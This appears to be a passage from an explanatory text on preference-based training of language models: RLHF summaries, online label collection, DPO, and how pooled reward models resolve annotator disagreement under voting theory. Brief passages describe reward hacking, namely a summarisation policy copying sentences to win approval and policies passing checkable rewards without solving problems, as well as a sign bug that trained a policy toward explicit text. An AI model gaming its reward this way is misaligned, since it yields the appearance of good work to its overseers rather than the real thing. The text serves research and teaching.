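| A model trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| That model after further training on 60,000 judgments | 80% | 74% |
| The human reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| A policy trained on 30,000 judgments | 40% | 62% |
| A policy trained on 15,000 judgments | 79% | 47% |

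The GPT-2 summaries beat human-written ones 96% of the time, a result the researchers called worrisome. They found that the policy was copying whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news.

The tuned model copied selectively. It began its summary with the post's first three words in 28% of all cases, but in only 0.2% of cases where the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". The reward model explains little of this, since the untuned model also skipped greetings.

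Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying was the easiest way to satisfy instructions that penalised unsupported statements but not copying. When the untuned model happened to copy a sentence, the summary was usually true, so training reinforced the habit. They checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that the policy made no unsupported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. The untuned model made none in 6 of 30 on both datasets. The model that imitated human summaries made none in only 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly, swapping names or running separate sentences together. The samples are small, but these gaps are too large to be chance.

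Under the second interpretation, annotators looked for copied text itself because it is quicker to spot than an error in a paraphrase. Ziegler and colleagues favour this explanation for why annotators preferred copied text to human-written summaries, which the first interpretation leaves unexplained. Annotators preferred even the first three sentences of the text to the human summaries 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 89% on news.

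The argument depends on the human summaries being accurate, but the researchers did not count errors in them. Reddit users write these summaries for their own posts and can easily mention something that the post leaves out. An annotator who followed the instructions carefully would have had to rate such a summary lower. Counting unsupported statements in the human summaries would help decide between the two readings. If there were few, annotators must have been rewarding something other than accuracy.

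Further training of the model that already imitated human summaries produced much less copying, 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news. That fits the formula for the best policy, since this model rarely copied to begin with. It was also far less accurate, with 11 of 30 summaries correct on Reddit and 20 of 30 on news, and annotators liked it less. With GPT-2 and these judgments, the developers did not get a policy that was both accurate and similar to a person in its writing.

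### Judging outputs while the policy changes

As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score outputs unlike those it learned from, which can teach the agent the wrong behavior. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies.

For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues therefore kept collecting judgments during training, which they call online collection, and retrained the reward model 19 times in each run. They scheduled three quarters of these additional judgments for the first half of training and paused training if annotators fell behind.

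Annotators preferred the online policy to one trained on 60,000 judgments collected in advance 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts, but its results table gives 64%.) This is weaker evidence for online collection than it looks, because a policy trained on 30,000 judgments also beat one trained on 60,000 by 60% to 40% on the same Reddit posts, and having less data is unlikely to be the reason. With 1,024 posts, the margin of error from the choice of posts is only about three points, so the difference must come mostly from luck in the training runs. Similar luck could account for a good part of the online policy's lead. For the stories, online collection made no difference.

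Collecting labels during training also caused a lot of trouble. Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, had to check their work while training was under way. By the time it identified a careless annotator, the reward model had often already learned from that person's answers. The hidden test questions also became easier to spot, because they used outputs from the starting model, and the policy's outputs looked less and less like those. And since the whole system ran at once, a bug in any part stopped everything.

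Ziegler and colleagues concluded that working in batches would be better: collect judgments, train the reward model, train the policy with the reward model fixed, and then collect judgments on the new policy's outputs. Annotators still see what the policy has learned to do, and there is time to check their answers before they are used for training.

The researchers also tried making the reward model and the policy a single network with two kinds of output, hoping that the reward model would improve along with the policy and become harder to exploit. This failed because the network had two million outputs to learn from as a policy but at most 60,000 judgments to learn from as a reward model. To stay accurate as a reward model, it had to train on the same judgments many times, and it began to memorise them.

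### The night the sign was wrong

During one run of the happy-story experiment, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the outputs with the lowest scores. This would normally have produced gibberish, because reversing the reward together with its KL penalty rewards the policy for moving away from ordinary language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, which cancelled the first reversal. The policy therefore kept writing fluent English as it learned to produce the lowest-scoring continuations.

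The instructions told annotators to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never to choose it. The policy soon wrote only explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The annotators followed the instructions correctly, but their consistent rejections trained the policy to produce the text they rejected.

The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. An annotator who repeatedly saw explicit text could probably tell that something was wrong, but could only report which of four continuations was happiest. The researchers suggest giving annotators something like the cord in Toyota's factories that lets any worker stop the production line.

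### Training without a separate reward model

DPO, the method that Sana and colleagues used in their lottery experiment, skips much of this machinery. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it by taking the formula for the best policy and solving it for the reward:

*r*(*y*) = *β* log(*π*(*y*) / *ρ*(*y*)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

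Any policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, and the reward can be read off from how far the policy has shifted each output's probability. The constant is very hard to compute, but annotators compare outputs for the same prompt, so it drops out of the difference. Let *w* be the output that the annotator chose and *l* the one they rejected. The predicted probability of that choice is

1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* = *β* log(*π*(*w*) / *ρ*(*w*)) − *β* log(*π*(*l*) / *ρ*(*l*)).

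DPO trains the policy to maximize the probability this formula assigns to the annotators' choices. At first the policy equals the starting model, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen output and halves that of the rejected one, then with *β* = 0.1 the predicted probability rises only to 0.535 and the loss falls to 0.626. To predict that the chosen output wins 62% of the time, the policy has to shift the odds between the two outputs by a factor of 148, as in the copying example.

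DPO also does without PPO, and the policy does not have to generate any text during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that it did as well as PPO or better. However, DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons. If the policy drifts towards outputs unlike any in that set, the procedure does not score them. The agent that played endless rallies in Pong had a similar problem. Developers can reduce the problem by collecting new comparisons and running DPO again.

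### What developers have kept and replaced

In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised up to September 2026), Lambert credits Ziegler and colleagues with formalising many of the terms still in use, including the reward model and the KL distance. Developers now usually train a model in three stages, first on examples of good answers, then on preferences, and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style and about wishes that are hard to quantify.

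DPO has become a standard tool for that stage. *Olmo 3* describes an open language model that did best overall when its developers used DPO between the other two stages. Training only on the preferred response from each pair made the model worse on every test, while DPO on the same pairs improved it, so the useful information seems to lie in the contrast between the two responses. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reviews ten technical reports from April 2025 to April 2026 and finds that developers of image generators have also settled on DPO, combined with GRPO, a relative of PPO.

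Reinforcement learning is still used alongside DPO even though it takes more compute. Lambert thinks it tends to improve models more but admits that the advantage is hard to quantify. GRPO reduces the compute needed by dropping PPO's second network. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

The source of the comparisons has changed more than the mathematics. Lambert's book describes a shift from human to synthetic data, in which a language model makes many of the comparisons. In *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) give two reasons: people are expensive, and they are too slow to keep judging a policy that changes every day. In one early method, Constitutional AI, a model used principles written by people to judge which answers were harmless.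 The survey also cites a study of summaries and dialogue in which AI feedback matched or surpassed human feedback, though it was more prone to problems with made-up facts and coherence. Some developers use no judge and assume that a larger model's answer is better than a smaller one's. When a model does the judging, human preferences enter the data only through the people who wrote the principles or trained the judge.

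Checkable rewards do not require human preferences. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) explains that a fixed rule replaces the learned reward model, for example by testing whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one or whether a program passes its tests. Annotators' habits cannot bias such a reward, but a policy may still find answers that pass the test without solving the problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers who train models for reasoning or agentic work often skip the preference stage.

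Many of them keep the KL penalty. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used it with a coefficient of 0.01 when training the open model OLMo 2 on checkable problems. That is weaker than the 0.03 and 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries, though the different reward scales limit the comparison.

Training also still depends on the starting model. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation word for word. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. Another, which started at about 0.5%, never learned. The two models also differed in size, but the researchers got the same pattern when they raised or lowered a single model's initial probability. When they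 gave partial credit for text close to the quotation, models could learn it even from a probability near zero. A reward model fitted to comparisons has an advantage here over a pass-or-fail test, which gives no credit for near misses, because it gives every output a graded score.

DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model whose training others have widely copied, learned mostly from problems with answers a program can check. No program can check whether an answer is tactful or has the right amount of detail. For the last stage of training, its developers therefore added general requests to the checkable problems and scored the answers to those requests with reward models trained on preferences.

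## What one pooled reward does with disagreement

A reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons must rank all outputs in a single order, even when the annotators would not agree on one. Pooling therefore settles their disagreements by some rule, which researchers have identified for fairly simple conditions.

### How the Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement

Developers usually turn comparisons of two outputs into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. As in the four-output formula that Ziegler and colleagues used, each output has a reward *r*, and people choose output *a* over output *b* with probability

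exp(*r*(*a*)) / (exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*))).

One way to derive the formula is to suppose that annotators judge each output by its true reward plus a random error, which assumes that they all share a single preference.

Suppose 55% of annotators always prefer a long answer to a medium one and 45% always prefer the medium one. The best-fitting gap between the two rewards is log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20. The gap would be the same if every annotator were nearly indifferent and picked the long answer 55% of the time, so the rewards don't show whether annotators are divided or nearly indifferent.

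*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they were following.

### Pooling as a Borda count

The pooled reward follows the majority when there are two outputs, but can go against the majority when there are three. Suppose annotators compare a long, a medium and a short answer to the same question, and see every pair equally often. Of these annotators, 55% rank the answers long, medium, short, and 45% rank them medium, short, long. The table shows how often each answer wins.

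| | Against long | Against medium | Against short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Medium | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Short | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

The long answer beats each rival by 55 to 45, but the pooled reward ranks the medium answer first. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, pooling ranks outputs by their average win rate, which gives the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. With three options, the Borda count awards two points for each first place and one for each second place. For every 100 annotators, the medium answer gets 145 points, the long one 110 and the short one 45.

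The proof starts from the point where training can no longer reduce the loss. There, every output *a* satisfies

Σ *σ*(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*c*)) = Σ *p*(*a*, *c*), summed over all other outputs *c*,

where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)) is the predicted win rate for a reward gap of *x*, and *p*(*a*, *c*) is the share of comparisons with *c* that *a* actually won. In other words, each output's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. A higher reward raises all of an output's predicted wins, so outputs with more wins end up with higher rewards.

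Solving these equations for the example gives rewards of 0 for the long answer, 0.53 for the medium one and −0.99 for the short one. The model predicts that the medium answer beats the long one 63% of the time, but annotators chose it only 45% of the time. Three rewards cannot match all three win rates here, so the model matches only each answer's total wins.

Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the result. With a KL penalty of *β* = 0.1 and a starting model that writes each answer equally often, the best possible policy writes the medium answer 99.5% of the time.

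The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any output any value. Under other conditions, pooling can amount to a different voting rule. If annotators compared the long and medium answers more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, the long answer would come first. It would also come first if they picked the best of all three at once, as Ziegler and colleagues' annotators did with four outputs, because the fitted rewards would then follow each answer's share of first choices. Real reward models are also trained on only a few outputs per prompt and must generalise across prompts. The theorem therefore indicates how pooling tends to behave but cannot predict how a particular reward model will rank two outputs.

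### When the compromise is welcome

Every annotator ranks the medium answer first or second, while 45% rank the long one last. If one answer has to serve everybody, many people would be happy with the medium one.

However, the medium answer wins only because the comparison includes the short one, which nobody ranks first. Without the short answer, the long answer wins by 55 to 45. In practice, the starting model writes the outputs that annotators compare, so its tendency to write short answers could determine whether the long or the medium answer wins.

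When there are only two options, pooling cannot produce a compromise between them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. Suppose 80% of users lose one point of benefit from the information and 20% gain twenty. Including the information benefits users by 3.2 points on average, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out.

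Comparisons don't show how much each person cares, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use them to rank outputs correctly by average benefit. Pooling does recover that ranking if people's judgments vary around the average in the same way for every output, but they don't here, because the grant information matters much more to some students than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

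Annotators can also gain by misreporting. If the 55% who like the long answer claim to prefer the short one to the medium one, the totals become 1.10 for long, 0.90 for medium and 1.00 for short, so the long answer wins. This works only if more than 35% of all annotators, or nearly two thirds of the long answer's supporters, misreport.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured how pooling affects a minority. It used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences, varied the groups' sizes, and tested how well one pooled reward model predicted each group's choices.

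| Ratio of the groups | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Three quarters of the smaller group's loss in accuracy had already happened at 2:1, where the model did slightly worse than guessing for that group. A developer could easily miss this because overall accuracy, weighted by group size, is about 69% at both 1:1 and 10:1.

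### What voting theory can and cannot settle

Social choice theory studies rules for combining people's preferences. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use the theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask them, and how to combine the answers. They expect this to produce fairer systems, better answers to factual questions, and wider acceptance of the result. It would also keep developers from repeating mistakes that voting theorists have understood for decades.

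To show that the choice of rule matters, they give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three voting rules elect three different options here. The Borda count elects C with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff first removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The head-to-head results form a cycle, in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest of these results, A's win over B, and so elects B.

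Nobody has found a perfect rule because there isn't one. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It turns any set of individual rankings into one complete and consistent ranking.
- It ranks one option above another whenever everyone does.
- Its order for two options depends only on how people rank those two.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, which is why the short answer could change the order of the other two.

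Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should relax the third condition and then choose among the many rules this allows, whose strengths and weaknesses are well known. They admit that some problems are new. For example, an election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model could give an enormous number of responses, so somebody has to decide which ones people will judge.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, checked reward learning against two such conditions, or axioms. Pareto optimality is Arrow's second condition. Under pairwise majority consistency, if the majority's choices on every pair form one ranking that the reward model can represent, the rule must return that ranking. In the example with three answers, the majorities rank them long, medium, short. A pooled reward with no restrictions puts medium first, so it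 violates pairwise majority consistency, though it satisfies Pareto optimality.

Ge and colleagues then studied linear rewards, which score each output by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that Bradley–Terry fitting, along with a wide class of similar methods, can violate both axioms. In the key step of the proof, as described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they add two almost identical options that everyone ranks the same way and show that the fitted reward ranks them in the opposite order.

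A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose answers differ in detail and in warmth. Everyone likes warmth, but 60% of annotators want more detail and 40% want less. They compare two answers to each of three prompts:

| Prompt | First answer's extra detail | First answer's extra warmth | Share who prefer the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 100% |

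The 40% dislike extra detail as much as they like extra warmth, so they reject the first answer to the second prompt. The first two prompts have the same vote split, so the reward gap between their answers should also be the same, about 0.4. But the second prompt's first answer has twice as much extra detail as the first prompt's. To keep the gap from doubling, the reward has to count warmth against an answer, and the best fit gives detail a weight of 0.36 and warmth a weight of −0.30. The votes on the third prompt favor a positive weight on warmth, but the difference in warmth there is too small to offset this. The fitted reward therefore ranks the two answers to the third prompt in the opposite order to every annotator.

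Ge and colleagues' result applies to rewards with fixed features. Reward models used in practice usually learn their features along with the weights. That flexibility could help them avoid such conflicts, but doesn't guarantee it.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule for linear rewards that meets both axioms. Like Copeland's rule, it scores each option by how many rivals it beats in majority votes, but it allows only rankings that respect unanimous preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that works on real data with gaps and cycles. It breaks the axioms less often than linear Bradley–Terry fitting, but its designers are still looking for a version that runs efficiently with many options.

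Another fix addresses near-copies. In the earlier example, the short answer helped the medium one by acting as a slightly worse version of it, and a language model can easily produce many such variants. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites work showing that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can make the result robust to copies.

### Giving reliable people more weight

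If annotators want the same thing but some judge more accurately than others, a developer can give the more accurate ones more weight. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) does this for simulated robots without knowing any correct answers. Several people judge the same pairs of clips, and the method estimates each person's reliability from how often they agree with the others.

This works because people who make independent errors agree more often than chance only to the extent that both tend to be right. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and each clip in a pair is equally likely to be the better one. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfection, their reliabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The covariance between two people's answers, which measures how much they vary together, is the product of their reliabilities. It is 0.16 between the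 first annotator and each of the others, but only 0.04 between those two. The method estimates the weights by finding the leading eigenvector of the table of covariances, which is the set of weights that best accounts for the shared pattern. When the weights are proportional to reliability, the vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple majority.

Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, close to the range an earlier study found in real annotators. They trained agents on three walking and running tasks. In most cases these agents did better than agents trained on majority votes or on any one person's answers, especially when people differed a lot in reliability.

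The method assumes that a majority of the crowd shares one goal and that people's errors are independent, and these tests used simulated crowds that met both assumptions. If annotators have different goals, the method can treat dissent as error. Someone who disagreed with the majority on every pair would get a negative weight, so the method would count their vote for one clip as a vote for the other. The same weights can reveal that a minority exists, and Chhan and colleagues propose using them to group people by what they want. Developers would need to form these groups before pooling the answers.

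### Training for the worst-off group

In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues first give each group its own reward model, then train a single policy to serve whichever group is worst off.

The first stage sorts annotators into groups. It starts with a fixed number of reward models, then alternates between assigning each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices and refitting each model to its assigned annotators. With 60 simulated annotators split evenly between two groups, this put every annotator in the right group after four rounds. In the second stage, each training step updates the policy to raise the reward of the group whose average reward is currently lowest.

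Suppose people value their first choice among the three answers at 1, their second at 0.6 and their last at 0. Without the KL penalty, the policy that does best for the worst-off group writes the long answer 29% of the time and the medium one 71% of the time, which gives both groups an average of 0.71. This result does not depend on the sizes of the groups, so it would be the same if the split were 99 to 1. *MPO* (2025) describes the method as a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the least favourable weights possible.

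In a first experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was a fairly easy case because the two preferences are compatible.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three pairs of simulated groups, and GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the untrained model. These are the average win rates over the three pairs:

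| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Pooled reward, groups 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled reward, groups 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Pooling at 1:1 is a fairer comparison for MaxMin-RLHF than pooling at 10:1, because the groups were the same size when the method sorted the annotators. The second group gains only about four points over pooling at 1:1, while the gap at 10:1 is large. The test used 50 prompts for each pair of groups, too few to rule out chance.

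The method also needs a way to tell which group is worst off. Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change its predicted choices, but it can change which group appears to have the lowest reward, so which group counts as worst off depends on how the developer sets each group's zero point. And because the method ignores group size, a few careless annotators who end up in their own group could steer the policy.

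### Predicting a range of rewards

A reward model can also report disagreement instead of hiding it. In the main version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning, it predicts a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *s* for each output. The probability that *a* beats *b* is then

Φ((*μ*(*a*) − *μ*(*b*)) / √(*s*(*a*)² + *s*(*b*)²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. A second version predicts a probability for each of several possible scores. Neither version needs to know who made each comparison.

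The researchers tested both on data from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model's input did not include which criterion the annotator had used. The researchers then had the model score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often it scored the harmful response higher.

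| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, judged by its lowest 1% | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged by its lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

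Predicting a distribution alone made the model slightly more likely to prefer the harmful response. The improvement came from scoring each response by the bottom of its range, which penalises responses that do well on one question and badly on the other. The mixture was also detectable from the models' output. In the version with means and deviations, the text of the response explained 53% of the variation in reward for the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% for the two halves.

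This kind of caution suits harmful requests, but it might not help the students in the Pell Grant example. If information about grants helps some people a lot and mildly annoys everyone else, its reward varies widely, so a penalty for variation lowers its score.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone cannot determine how large the spread is, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the method's predicted choices unchanged. They add two yes-or-no labels for each response, one for whether it is better than a low standard and one for whether it is better than a high one. Suppose those standards are −1 and 1, and a response passes the first with probability 0.84 and the second with probability 0.5. The 0.5 means that its mean is 1, and the 0.84 means that −1 is one standard deviation below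 the mean, so the standard deviation is 2.

Fang and colleagues report that their method produced better reward models and policies than earlier methods on four datasets where annotators or AI judges often disagree. However, they created the extra labels from the scores of other reward models or AI judges, so the estimated spread depends on those scores as well as on the annotators' disagreement.

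A mean and standard deviation also cannot distinguish an answer that half the public loves and half hates from one with the same average and spread but most opinions in the middle. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) generates rewards with the technique behind many image generators, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Running the model many times on the same answer gives a distribution of rewards, which can have several peaks. In a comparison with repeated human ratings, the distributions had more peaks where people disagreed more.

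When the model learns only from comparisons, each winning answer gets an artificial reward one point higher than the loser's. Two peaks in the predicted reward distribution may then mean only that similar answers won some comparisons and lost others. For ordinary training, the model averages samples from this distribution into one number, which again hides the disagreement. To use information about disagreement, a developer has to choose another way to turn the distribution into a decision.

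### Giving each view its share

If 50.1% of people prefer one answer and 49.9% prefer another, training on their pooled preferences without a KL penalty produces a policy that always gives the first. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want the policy to give each answer about as often as people rank it first. They also want to limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, so that no group smaller than the whole population can get its favourite answer every time.

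The simplest rule with both properties is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives their first choice. In the example with three answers, it gives the long one 55% of the time and the medium one 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues show that neither pooling nor Nash learning has either property. (Nash learning looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a majority of comparisons, and here it would always give the long answer.)

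Random dictatorship requires knowing everyone's first choice, and comparisons do not always reveal it. If half the population ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair is tied, and A and C each have half the first choices. If the two halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair is still tied, but B and C each have half the first choices.

Comparisons do limit an option's share of first choices. Everyone who ranks it first also prefers it to each rival, so that share cannot exceed its lowest win rate. For the long, medium and short answers, the limits are 55%, 45% and 0%. Because these add up to 100%, they are the exact shares. In general, Kim and colleagues work out all the shares that fit the comparisons and build a policy close to them, without needing to know who belongs to which group. They tested the method on recommendation tasks and language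 models, and can adjust it to favour an option that beats every rival by a majority.

Proportionality is a good aim for matters of taste, or for requests with several reasonable answers. But if 5% of annotators preferred an insulting answer, an exactly proportional policy would insult 5% of users. Such a policy also doesn't match answers to individual users, so someone who wants a medium-length answer may still get a long one.

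### Learning a behaviour for each user

A system that can behave differently for different people doesn't need one compromise. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns from a crowd's comparisons without knowing who made them, then adapts to a new user who answers a few questions. The tasks are simulated driving, reaching for targets, a humanoid robot and kitchen work. In the driving task, people may care about speed, keeping to the right-hand lane or avoiding collisions.

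The method, called P3L, has four steps:

1. A neural network turns each recorded behaviour into a list of numbers.
2. For every comparison, the method subtracts the rejected behaviour's list from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, then finds the main directions in which these differences vary.
3. A new user compares some behaviours, and each direction gets more weight the better it predicts their choices.
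4. The weighted directions form a reward for that user, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on it.

The method keeps each direction and its opposite, because one person may want more speed and another less. Suppose "faster" gives a user's choices an average probability of 0.9, so "slower" gives them 0.1. The method weights the two directions in the same proportion, so the reward strongly favours speed. If the user doesn't care about lanes, "keep right" and "keep left" both get 0.5 and cancel out.

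Kalra and colleagues compared P3L with an earlier method that needs to know which annotator made each comparison. P3L predicted new users' choices more accurately, trained policies that performed about as well, and needed far fewer resources to train. It also worked for users whose preferences were unlike those in the original data, and it can use however many answers a user gives.

The crowd's opinions may contribute less than the description suggests. Reversing an annotator's answer only changes the sign of one difference, and signs barely affect principal component analysis because they change only the average that it subtracts at the start. The directions therefore mostly reflect how the recorded behaviours differ, and the new user's own answers mostly determine what is rewarded.

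## Giving each person a reward model and voting on the outputs

Pooling people's preferences into one reward settles their disagreements during training, before there are any particular outputs to disagree about. A developer can instead predict each person's preferences separately and combine the predictions only when choosing an output. Jury learning does this for comments people have written, and several research groups have tried it on text from language models.

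### Predicting who would agree with a statement

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) built a system that writes statements a divided group might accept. Groups of four or five people in the UK each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, generated 16 candidate statements from these opinions. A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each candidate.

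The researchers used one reward model for everyone, but it took a person's written opinion as input along with the candidate statement, so the same statement could score differently for different people. Unlike jury learning, it needed no earlier ratings from the people whose preferences it predicted. The researchers trained it on 10,434 comparisons derived from previous groups' ratings. Participants in those groups had rated every statement twice, and the researchers excluded the one-third whose two sets of ratings were too inconsistent.

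To combine the predictions, the system uses a social welfare function, a formula from economics that turns individuals' benefits into one figure for the group. If *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s predicted agreement and the group has *n* members, the group's score is

*W* = ((1/*n*) Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−*α*))^(1/(1−*α*)).

The number *α* sets how much weight goes to the people who agree least. At *α* = 0 the score is the ordinary average. At *α* = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean takes its place. As *α* grows, the score approaches the lowest one in the group. Suppose the model predicts these levels of agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, for two statements and three people:

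| Statement | Predicted agreement | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 6, 6, 2 | 4.67 | 4.16 | 2 |
| Cautious | 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 4 |

The average selects the bold statement, and the other two measures select the cautious one.

Bakker and colleagues tested the averaging version of the system against three simpler versions. Group members started on different sides on about half the questions. The table shows how often, on those questions, each version produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

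| Version | Unanimous agreement on disputed questions |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla with instructions only | 33.8% |
| Chinchilla with three examples | 31.6% |
| Chinchilla after training on highly rated statements | 31.9% |
| The same, choosing the best of 16 by predicted agreement | 40.8% |

The extra training raised average ratings more than the selection step did, but only selection made unanimity more common. Participants preferred their favourite generated statement to their favourite opinion from another group member 65% of the time. That comparison was fairly easy to win, because the people who wrote the opinions were not looking for a compromise. Participants whose opinions the researchers had secretly left out agreed with the result 0.47 points less, which is a better sign that the system used what people wrote.

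The choice of *α* made no reliable difference. Statements chosen by the average, the geometric mean or the lowest score did no better on the measure used to choose them than statements chosen by the other two. Statements chosen by the average even satisfied the least happy member better than those chosen by the lowest score. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the average already favours statements that dissenters can accept.

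Another reason may be that the reward model was trained on pairs of statements rated by the same person, which leaves each person's zero point arbitrary, as each group's is in MaxMin-RLHF. The zero points don't affect which statement has the highest average, but they can change who appears least satisfied.

### Replacing scores with a simulated election

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor called the Habermas Machine. It combines predicted rankings instead of scores, so the scores' zero points no longer matter. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons for the change. Adding up scores assumes that people's strength of feeling is comparable, and it may reward people who exaggerate.

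For each question, the process runs as follows:

1. Up to five people write their opinions in private.
2. The machine writes 16 candidate statements, predicts how each person would rank them, and holds a simulated election. It repeats this to get several winners, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) puts the number at four.
3. The participants rank those winners themselves, and a second election picks one.
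4. The participants criticise the chosen statement, and the machine repeats the process with their criticisms to produce a revised one.

Both elections use the Schulze method, which elects any statement that beats every other in head-to-head votes. If the majorities form a cycle, the method uses their sizes to find a winner.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups and asking one member of each to mediate, with a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and the machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105. But participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly when the researchers corrected for length.

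Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have liked whatever came last, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements ignored the criticisms. The statements that used the criticisms still ranked higher. Agreement within groups on the underlying questions also rose by about eight percentage points on one measure, but it did not rise in groups whose members only read each other's opinions.

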